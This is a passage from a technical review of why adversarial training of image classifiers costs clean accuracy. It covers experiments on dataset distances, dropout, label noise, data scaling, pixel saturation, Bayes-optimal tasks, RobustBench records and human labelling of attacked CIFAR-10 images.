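In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversarially trained network lost clean accuracy almost only on new images. It classified 99.84% of the training images correctly, compared with 100.00% for the ordinary network. The table compares the drop in clean test accuracy across their four datasets and lists the robustness ratios from the measured distances.

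| Dataset | Robustness ratio | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (smaller network) | 0.27 | 99.20% | 99.31% | 97.21% | 2.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 93.81% | 83.51% | 43.51% | 49.94 |
| SVHN | 0.66 | 95.85% | 91.68% | 54.17% | 25.74 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.06 | 93.47% | 90.33% | 82.25% | 8.23 |

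The robustness ratio does not predict how much clean accuracy is lost. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same ratio, but adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on MNIST. SVHN has the highest ratio and lost only four points. The datasets differ in size and content, and the networks differ too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the distance between classes determines the loss of accuracy. The dataset that lost the most accuracy also has the largest robust generalization gap.

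Yang and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop in accuracy: that training methods don't make networks smooth enough near the data, and that the trained networks generalize badly. They compared several methods on CIFAR-10, including gradient regularization, which penalizes a loss function that changes quickly with the input, and local linearity regularization, which penalizes one that is far from linear within the perturbation radius.

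| Training method | Clean | Under ten-step attack | Under stronger attack | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 19.15% | 3.94 |
| Local linearity regularization | 91.44% | 22.05% | 14.58% | 4.50 |
| Robust self-training | 83.87% | 41.75% | 40.06% | 43.54 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 42.11% | 49.94 |
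| TRADES | 84.46% | 48.58% | 46.05% | 42.65 |

A small gap isn't always good. The two regularization methods have small gaps because their networks fail under attack on about three quarters of the training images as well. Gradient regularization also loses more clean accuracy than adversarial training and provides half the robustness.

The main attack in these experiments was weak. It took ten steps, each in the direction that most increased the loss, and moved back within the allowed radius whenever a step went outside it. A reviewer of the conference paper by Yang and colleagues objected that this attack cannot measure true robustness. An appendix repeats the experiments with an attack that takes 20 steps toward each wrong class in turn. This attack lowered most accuracies under attack by one to five points and left the three most robust methods in the same order, but local linearity regularization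 lost a third of its apparent robustness. After seeing these results, the reviewer accepted the evaluation but still found the discussion of generalization weak.

Another reviewer pointed out exceptions to the claim that smoother networks are more robust. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularization produced a smoother network than TRADES at its weakest setting, with an estimated Lipschitz constant of 887 compared with 2,145 for TRADES. But under attack it classified 62% of the test images correctly, compared with 80% for TRADES. A smooth network can still misclassify an image, or classify it correctly by too small a margin to withstand an attack.

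To test generalization more directly, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. On CIFAR-10, dropout reduced the robust generalization gap of TRADES from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised accuracy under the ten-step attack from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 84.46% to 84.69%. With adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

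The gap narrowed mostly because the networks did worse on the training images. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 91% to 79% on the training images (calculated by adding the gap to the test accuracy), while it rose by less than four points on the test images. On SVHN, dropout cut the gap of TRADES to 6 points and raised its test accuracy under attack to 63%, but the network then failed under attack on 31% of its training images, so the generalization gap no longer accounts for most of its errors.

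The experiment supports Yang and colleagues' view that better generalization helps, but it doesn't show that poor generalization is the whole problem. One reviewer said that dropout "is not a solution", because no network in the paper is both robust and accurate on the harder datasets. Two reviewers asked for a comparison with early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which early stopping was the only remedy that helped. Each of their figures also comes from a single training run.

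A nearest-neighbour classifier classifies slightly perturbed training images correctly, because each one stays closest to its original. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) reports successful attacks on CIFAR-10 training images against a publicly available, adversarially trained network, and concludes that adversarial training produces less robust classifiers than the nearest-neighbour rule. This is a fair criticism of how well networks fit their training set. But the paper guarantees high accuracy on attacked test images only as the number of training images goes to infinity, so the nearest-neighbour rule doesn't solve the problem of new images either.

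### Wrong labels in the training set

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, examined wrong labels as a cause of vulnerability. A large network can fit a mislabelled training image with little loss of clean accuracy, because few test images resemble it closely. But an adversary can move nearby test images into the region the network labels wrongly. Sanyal and colleagues prove that if most inputs lie in a modest number of small balls, and each ball contains a mislabelled training example, then any classifier that fits every training label is vulnerable on most inputs.

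They also found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and robustly trained networks failed to fit some of them. Robust training may also prevent networks from fitting unusual images with correct labels, which could reduce clean accuracy by causing errors on similar test images.

The theorem fits CIFAR-10 poorly at the usual radius of 0.031. A typical image is almost 0.48 from its nearest neighbour, so few test images can lie within that radius of a mislabelled one. To affect more of them, a wrong label would have to change the network's predictions well beyond the image that carries it. A failure to fit unusual images also can't explain much of the lost accuracy in Yang and colleagues' network, which correctly labelled all but 0.16% of the unperturbed training images. Sanyal and colleagues themselves found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

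### The amount of data

Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.14. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

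They suggest a simple reason for the constant gain per doubling. Suppose the answer on a test image depends only on the few most similar training images. The nth training image then has a chance of about 1/n of being among them. Doubling the training set from n to 2n images therefore produces about the same number of improvements whatever n is, because the sum of 1/i from n to 2n is always close to 0.69.

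With all 50,000 training images, certified robust accuracy was about 62%. If each doubling of the training set kept adding about 5 points, matching the ordinary network's clean accuracy of 94% would take another 6.4 doublings, or about 4 million images. That estimate is probably too low, because the curve has to flatten as it approaches 100%, and on MNIST it already does. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the curve is nearly flat at first and then rises, so the gain per doubling is constant only in the middle of the curve.

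Prach and Lampert also trained on up to a million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. The improvement continued beyond 50,000 images, but it eventually slowed for the Lipschitz networks. They say this may be because they did not enlarge the networks or because the artificial images were of lower quality.

Ding and colleagues found a similar effect with adversarial training. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 1,000 images to all 50,000, accuracy under attack rose at every step on test images but fell on training images. On most versions of MNIST, the gains stopped at about 27,000 training images.

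These experiments are good evidence that more data makes networks more robust at the usual radii. They are weaker evidence about the trade-off, because clean and robust accuracy could both improve while robust training still gives lower clean accuracy than standard training. However, Raghunathan and colleagues found that this gap shrinks as the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images grows.

### Faint directions in the images

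The No Free Robustness theorem depends on a coordinate that reveals the label but is so small that an adversary can erase it. To look for something similar in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert computed its principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained new networks on images that kept only some of the 3,072 components. The table gives results on test images.

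| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | No better than guessing |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given just those components classified 85% of the test images correctly. With just the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance, accuracy was still 39%. A Lipschitz network could not use components 513 to 3,072 even to classify the training images.

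The fourth row comes closest to the theoretical example. Like the corners of the hypercube, the first 16 components are large and let a network fit the training labels, but they generalize poorly. The faint components resemble the last coordinate, which generalizes well but which a robust classifier cannot use. With both groups together, ordinary training works but robust training mostly fails.

Components 17 to 512 have no counterpart in the theorem. They are large enough for a robust network to use, and they generalize. The first 512 components alone give 61% certified robust accuracy, almost as much as the full images. They also give 91% clean accuracy, so an ordinary network loses only 3 points without the fainter components. Prach and Lampert trained only one architecture with two loss functions, and its clean accuracy was 16 points lower when they trained it for robustness. Most of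 that drop must come from something other than losing the fainter components, perhaps from faint differences within the first 512.

Even the first 16 components are not an arbitrary lookup table, because they give 31% certified robust accuracy where guessing would give 10%.

The adversary is also weaker than in the theorem. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an image typically differs from the average image by an l2 distance of about 14. The part of that difference in components 513 to 3,072 is typically about 2 long, or 14 times the radius. The adversary therefore cannot erase these components the way it erases the last coordinate in the theorem, and can only change them in the direction a particular classifier is most sensitive to.

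In the last 1,024 components, by contrast, the typical length is only 0.2. Two images are about 0.28 apart, twice the radius, so many of the balls around images overlap and no classifier could be robust on most images. For components 513 to 3,072, the typical distance between two images is about 2.8, and a function that is robust on most training images probably exists. Training the Lipschitz network did not find one, but this does not prove that faintness alone makes these components useless.

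### The distribution of pixel values

Ding and colleagues changed the images themselves while keeping them recognizable. For CIFAR-10 they pushed each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12.$$

At p = 2, the image stays the same. At p = 8, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = ∞ every value except exact mid-grey becomes 0 or 1. They trained and tested new networks on each version, always at a radius of 8/255.

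| Saturation level p | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original images and level 16, accuracy under attack rose by 36 points, while the same networks' clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points. The content of the images and their difficulty for an ordinary network hardly changed. The distribution of pixel values can therefore greatly affect robust accuracy even when the task is otherwise the same.

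Adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy on saturated images, by 13.0 points at level 16 compared with 9.6 on the original images. The loss disappeared only at p = ∞, where ordinary networks had become less accurate. From level 4 onwards, adversarially trained networks reached about 80% clean accuracy, the same as any network trained on fully black-and-white values. The adversarially trained networks may have used little more than whether each value was above or below one half, which the adversary could no longer easily change.

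Saturation also changes the effect of a fixed perturbation radius. At p = 8, a pixel value of 0.51 becomes 0.69, and lowering that by 0.031 corresponds to a change of only 0.005 in the original value. For an original value of 0.9, the same perturbation corresponds to a change of 0.1. Saturation thus weakens the adversary on mid-grey pixels and strengthens it on very bright and very dark ones. Saturating the inputs would not defend a classifier on the original images, because the adversary would perturb them before saturation, which would then magnify small changes near one half.

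Ding and colleagues explain why clean and robust accuracy can differ like this. An invertible change to the images doesn't affect the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier can undo the change first, but it can greatly affect robust accuracy. On images of random static, a classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy whether the label depends on a single pixel value or on whether the average of all 3,072 values is above one half. An adversary with a radius of 8/255 can change the label for only about 6% of images in the first task, but for at least 91% in the second.

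#### Distance as an explanation

Saturation also moves images apart, which could explain the improvement and would be consistent with the objection. Ding and colleagues measured the l2 distance from images to their nearer neighbours in other classes and averaged it over the images closest to another class. This average distance grew steadily with saturation, and accuracy under attack generally rose with it.

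They then tested whether distance was the cause by comparing versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes. One version had smoothed digits with grey edges. The other two had the original digits and digits rounded to black and white, both with contrast reduced so that the distances matched. At a distance of 6.85 and an l-infinity radius of 0.3, adversarially trained networks correctly classified 89.6% of the smoothed digits under attack, 94.9% of the original ones and 98.5% of the black-and-white ones. The error rate was about seven times as high on the smoothed digits as on the black-and-white ones.

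After the reduction in contrast, the black-and-white digits have pixel values of about 0.1 and 0.9. A perturbation of 0.3 cannot move either value past one half, so rounding each pixel undoes the attack. Rounding does not protect grey edges in this way, even when the images as a whole are equally far apart. Ding and colleagues also proved by computer that a network trained on full-contrast black-and-white digits, with 97.65% clean accuracy, had a robust error of at most 3.00%. The same method gave a bound of 37.70% for the original digits.

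This comparison shows that average distance cannot fully explain robust accuracy, but it covers only MNIST. Distance could still explain more of the effect on CIFAR-10. The comparison also uses average l2 distances, whereas premise 1 concerns the smallest l-infinity distances.

A pixel value at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction without leaving the allowed range, so saturation greatly reduces the number of images an adversary can reach. Ding and colleagues ruled this out as the reason classifiers are more accurate under attack on saturated images. When they let the attack leave the range, which restored the full perturbation ball, accuracy under attack on fully saturated CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

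Their experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, shows how strongly the representation affects how much accuracy is lost. On the original images, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2%, and accuracy under attack was 65.3%. They then replaced every image with a black-and-white drawing of its edges. The drawings contain less information, and ordinary training on them reached only 88.3%. But adversarial training on them reached 87.2% clean accuracy and 86.6% under attack, both higher than on the original images. As with saturation, the adversary could change only the finished drawing, not the original photograph.

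### Tasks with a known optimal classifier

For photographs, nobody knows how accurate and robust the best classifier would be. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) avoided this problem by generating images from distributions they knew exactly. They fitted a separate model to real images of each class, such as smiling and non-smiling faces, and drew new images from the models. Each model is a mixture of bell curves, each spread widely along a few directions and very narrowly along all the others. The Bayes-optimal classifier computes an image's density under both models and picks the class with the higher density. It was nearly 100% accurate on all 15 of their two-class tasks, 12 with faces and 3 with handwritten digits.

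The optimal classifier's robustness depends on whether the two classes have equally narrow spreads. Suppose two one-dimensional classes are both centered at 0, the first with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal classifier assigns inputs within 0.03 of 0 to the first class and is 98.7% accurate. An adversary with a radius of 0.05 can push every input of the first class over that boundary, so robust accuracy is about 47%. Moving the boundary out to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy to 96.0% and raises robust accuracy to 94.0%.

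Richardson and Weiss prove that if the narrow spreads are instead equal in all components of both models, the optimal classifier becomes robust as the spread shrinks. It then withstands nearly any perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between the two classes' surfaces, regardless of the number of pixels. This is similar to the theorem of Yang and colleagues, except that the robust classifier here is also optimal for a distribution that resembles images.

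Richardson and Weiss trained several classifiers on images from the symmetric versions of all 15 tasks and measured the average l2 perturbation needed to change a correct answer. For smiling faces, the results were:

| Classifier | Average perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

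Perturbations of the face images are almost invisible below about 1.5 but clearly change the picture at around 3. The convolutional network was accurate but fragile on all 15 tasks. More layers, more filters and up to a million training images made no significant difference. A network was fragile even on a toy task where each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face and the optimal boundary was a flat surface halfway between the two faces.

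The support vector machine with a radial kernel compares an input with selected training images and finds the boundary with the largest margin after a fixed transformation. With a suitable kernel width, it learned a robust classifier from the same data. So on these tasks a robust and accurate classifier exists, and an efficient algorithm can find one from the available data, but ordinary training of convolutional networks does not.

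Richardson and Weiss also tried robust training, using TRADES at several strengths on convolutional networks. The networks became more robust but less accurate, whereas the optimal classifier and the radial support vector machine were both robust and accurate. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the learning method can cause a measured trade-off that the task doesn't require.

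The tasks are much easier than CIFAR-10, though, because each has only two classes, the images are slightly blurred, and the optimal classifier makes almost no mistakes. Richardson and Weiss report the same trend on real images, but the optimal classifier there is unknown, so they can only compare learning methods with each other. They also imposed the equal spreads that make the optimal classifier robust, so their result does not show that real photographs have equal spreads.

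## What trained models and people achieve at the usual radii

The most robust network on CIFAR-10 today is about 94% accurate on clean images and 74% accurate under attack. The best ordinary models are more than 99% accurate on clean images.

### Current records

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 entry was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench entries with that of ordinary models. The table combines these sources and uses the l-infinity norm throughout.

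| Dataset and radius | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best ordinary model | 99.50% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best ordinary model | 91.00% | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust entry | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.8 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, but only 1.1 points less than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network whose two numbers give its depth and width. Neither difference isolates the effect of robust training. The best ordinary models have different architectures, and some were trained on very large outside collections of images. The WideResNet-28-10 is much smaller than the robust network and was trained on far fewer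 images.

Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. Robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. In two cases across the four benchmarks, the robust network was 0.4 points more accurate. Many of the ordinary networks used older training recipes, so the real losses may be larger. Nobody has published the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the record holder's exact architecture.

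Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher ImageNet figure, from outside RobustBench, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion web images. To save computation, they started with small images and a one-step attack, then switched briefly to full-size images and a three-step attack. The network reached 71.0% accuracy under attack on 5,000 test images, 20 points below the best clean accuracy.

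### The standard attacks

These figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail:

1. Auto-PGD takes many small steps that increase the network's loss and adjusts the step size as it goes.
2. A targeted version of Auto-PGD steers toward chosen wrong classes, using a loss that stays the same when all class scores grow by the same factor.
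3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the image into a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches and looks only at the network's outputs, so it works even when gradients are useless.

According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular because its settings are fixed, its attacks are diverse, and it checks automatically that they have converged. Some papers use shortcuts, such as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which uses three attacks on a quarter of the test images and reports accuracies about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's.

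Even the full set can overstate robustness. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies a trained robust network by suppressing small deviations of its internal features from their averages. The paper reported that this raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. But suppressing small deviations can make the network's output locally flat, which leaves a gradient attack with no direction to follow. RobustBench also lists the result of an attack that uses an approximate gradient for such operations. That attack reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

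The same happened on CIFAR-100, where a reported gain from 42.67% to 44.78% became a small loss, to 42.25%. The table's 62.12% for ImageNet comes from the same method, applied to a network that started at 59.56%. If AutoAttack overstates this result by a similar amount, most or all of the gain disappears.

### The gap since 2018

The best-known robust network of 2018 had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under attack. The record holder's accuracies are 6.5 and 29.7 points higher. Much of the improvement came from training on images that a separate network generated in the style of CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists several networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, that differ mainly in their training images.

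| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The quality of the generated images seems to matter at least as much as their number, since 50 million from the better generator helped more than 100 million from an earlier one. Training details also changed between these papers, so the table is not a controlled experiment, but it fits Prach and Lampert's finding that robust accuracy rises with each doubling of the training set.

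Larger networks and longer training account for most of the remaining progress. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct. They also showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of training they received. A network less than a third the size of the 2023 network in the table, trained with the same computation but on more images, reached 71.59% accuracy under attack.

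On ImageNet, Bunzel found that the average clean accuracy of robust entries rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.54% to 91.00%. The gap shrank from 25 points to just under 14.

The record holder has higher clean and robust accuracy than the 2018 network, so much of the 2018 network's loss of clean accuracy was not necessary for its level of robustness. Such a result can refute a claim that a certain loss is unavoidable, provided that stronger attacks don't later lower the measured robust accuracy. But the remaining gap doesn't show that the rest of the loss is unavoidable, because researchers may not have found the right method.

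Robust accuracy could probably still improve at the current level of clean accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that covers 5.94% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and expanding it by this radius increases its coverage to only 18.13%. The record-holding model has a similar clean error, 6.32%, but its error under attack is 26.29%. Concentration of measure would therefore allow about eight more points of robust accuracy, if a network's errors could be confined to a region that expands as little.

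### Certified accuracy

Certified robust accuracy is much lower. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes one network with a proof of robustness at 8/255, a small convolutional network from 2020. Its certified robust accuracy is 32.24%. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, 50 points below that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The proof is nearly tight, since the network's accuracy under attack is only 32.64%. The low certified accuracy is therefore due to how the network classifies images after being trained in a way that made the proof possible.

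Certified accuracy is higher at smaller radii. It reached 62.84% at 2/255 in 2023, and Prach and Lampert's networks reached about 62% at an l2 radius of 0.14. No certified result comes close to the accuracy of the best networks under attack, so the 73.71% record remains an upper bound on robust accuracy that a stronger attack could lower.

### Methods that aim to reduce the trade-off

Some systems combine an accurate network with a robust one. Suppose a system averages their class probabilities, giving the robust network a weight of w and the ordinary one a weight of 1 − w. At worst, an adversary makes the ordinary network completely certain of a wrong class. The right class y still beats every other class j if the robust network's probabilities r satisfy

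$$r_y-r_j>\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

With w = 0.8, a lead of 0.25 is enough for the robust network to decide the answer. The ordinary network decides only when that lead is smaller, which can correct some of the robust network's errors on clean images.

Two such systems on RobustBench use more elaborate ways of mixing. MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under an attack adapted to it. Adaptive smoothing, which uses a third network to control the mix, has 95.23% and 68.06%. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images, the kind of model each system uses as its robust half, has 93.25% and 70.69%. So mixing raises clean accuracy by about two points and lowers accuracy under attack by between one and 2.6 points. Both systems are more accurate on clean images than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but 4.3 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

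Other methods change adversarial training itself. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much an attack changes a network's class scores. In an ordinary network, the scores change more on images where the attack causes an error than on other images, while in an adversarially trained network they change less. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training makes the scores on difficult images too insensitive to perturbations, which leaves the decision boundary in the wrong place. But the measurement doesn't rule out that difficult images may start closer to the boundary, so that a small change in their scores is enough to cause an error.

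Their method encourages a network's internal representation h to change in proportion to the perturbation. If an attack changes an image x by Δ, the aim is roughly

$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big)\quad\text{for every }\mu\text{ between 0 and 1},$$

so half the perturbation should cause half the change.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, pursue the same aim and add an experiment that bears more directly on the loss of clean accuracy. They identified training images that a perturbation a tenth of the usual size could push across the decision boundary. In the small network they tested, training with weaker perturbations on these images hardly affected robust accuracy but could raise clean accuracy, while doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robust accuracy. This supports the objection's claim that part of the loss of clean accuracy comes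 from the training method.

Both papers report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than a dozen or more earlier methods. The comparisons are with other forms of adversarial training, so they don't show that the accuracy loss relative to ordinary training has disappeared. A WideResNet-34-10 trained without additional images, one of the strongest entries of its kind on RobustBench, has 88.71% clean accuracy and 57.81% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy is still six points below that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

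The choice of attack matters when testing these methods. Yang and colleagues found that local linearity regularization, which has a similar aim, lost a third of its apparent robustness under a stronger attack. Wang and Liu tested their method with AutoAttack, which makes their comparison more reliable. Neither group tried its method on networks as large as the record holder, and the benefit might shrink with hundreds of millions of training images.

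### How far scaling might go

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much further larger networks and more data could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss from its number of parameters N, its number of training images D and the quality of the images. For perfect generated images, one formula becomes

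$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but the 0.48 remains. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or 89.8%. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Halving both takes about 370 times as much computation.

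Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would require 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 about 3,000 years, and it is nearly a billion times the computation behind their record. The estimate is approximate, since the formula with the rounded constants above gives 88.7% for that much computation. They conclude that relying on scale alone is impractical and that better algorithms and architectures are necessary.

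The 90% limit is much less certain than the finding that progress is slow. Another of their formulas has a constant of 0.52, which lowers the limit to 86.8%. With images from one of the best real generators, the first formula gives a limit of about 84%. The networks used to fit the curve used at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the forecast extends it by a factor of four billion. All of them were WideResNets trained with TRADES, and another architecture or training method could have a different limit. The formula also can't show whether clean accuracy has to fall, because its loss combines errors on clean and perturbed images.

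Bartoldson and colleagues' network still held the RobustBench record two years later, after the stronger attack had lowered MeanSparse's result.

### Perturbed images that people label differently

AutoAttack fooled the record holder on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of Bartoldson's team labelled these perturbed images without a time limit and rated their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the perturbed images.

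On average, the people labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 perturbed images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call a perturbed image "invalid" if it no longer clearly shows its original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. In one example, a picture of a horse looks like a dog after the attack.

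This is direct evidence against the assumption that the true label stays constant within the radius. Tramèr and colleagues had shown label changes on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but this trial used the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031. The smallest distance between a CIFAR-10 test image and a training image with a different label is 0.220, so the balls of radius 0.031 around them don't overlap, yet the class that people see changes inside some of these balls. An image that people call a dog can therefore be seven times closer to a photograph of a horse than any dog photograph in the training set is.

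The function described in the objection still exists, but it would call the dog-like image a horse. If all 727 images are really invalid, a classifier that always agrees with people could have a robust accuracy of at most 92.7% by the usual scoring. Its clean accuracy need not suffer, because it can still label the original photographs correctly. Robust accuracy conflicts with clean accuracy only if images like the perturbed ones also occur naturally with the label that people give them.

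The invalid images account for about 28% of the record-holding model's errors under attack, and removing them from the test raises its accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the weaker attack used in training can produce such images. Adversarial training would then train a network to label an image that looks like a dog as a horse, which might reduce clean accuracy. They give only preliminary examples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

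The count of 727 is rough. The labellers were three colleagues and one AI model, and an image can count as invalid even if people didn't recognize the original. People were wrong on 11% to 15% of the originals, depending on whether "25% lower" means percentage points or a proportion, so some of the invalid images may have been unclear before the attack. It may be a coincidence that the human accuracy of 90.46% is close to the fitted limit of 89.8%, though Bartoldson and colleagues treat each figure as support for the other. The human figure depends on which images fooled one network, and the fitted limit changes by several points with the choice of formula.

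By contrast, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. They attribute the difference to how many images a network accepts as members of a class. They started from random static and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of one class varied along only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Across 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range of images were more robust, but even the most robust ones accepted a far wider range than that of natural images.

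This supports the idea that today's robust networks are still far from human perception. However, the comparison is uneven because it compares everything a network accepts with natural photographs, while people also recognize cats in drawings and noisy pictures. The claim about perturbations is also too general, since the trial by Bartoldson and colleagues shows that attacks on a very robust network often fool people.

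### Human vision as proof that both are possible

Human vision supports the existence argument of Nakkiran and of Prach and Lampert to a degree that depends on which network the attack targets and how long people can look. Bartoldson and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 in which Elsayed and colleagues perturbed images to fool ordinary convolutional networks. The perturbations made people less accurate when they saw the images only briefly and had to answer quickly, but small perturbations generally did not affect people's answers when they had enough time.

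Gaziv and colleagues (2023) applied small l2 perturbations to detailed ImageNet photographs and found that people were easier to fool when the attacked network had been trained to be robust. People therefore look much more robust when they are tested with perturbations made for a fragile network. Extra time may not help people classify the images in this study. Guo and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the primate visual system are also susceptible to adversarial perturbations.

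None of these experiments measures people's robust accuracy in the sense used for networks. That would require searching for the worst perturbation for each person, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answers. The 90.46% is accuracy on images chosen to fool a network, so it is an upper estimate of people's robust accuracy, like the result of a weak attack on a network. Bartoldson and colleagues make the same qualification.

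People also make errors on clean CIFAR-10 images. If they made errors only on the originals of the 2,629 images, their clean accuracy would be 96% to 97%, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model. So even on generous assumptions, human vision has about 96% clean and 90% robust accuracy. Both figures are higher than the record holder's, which suggests that networks can still improve. But they do not show that any classifier can match the best ordinary models on clean images while staying correct on nearly all perturbed ones.

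Human vision is also weak evidence about learnability, because people learn from years of visual experience and not from 50,000 small photographs.
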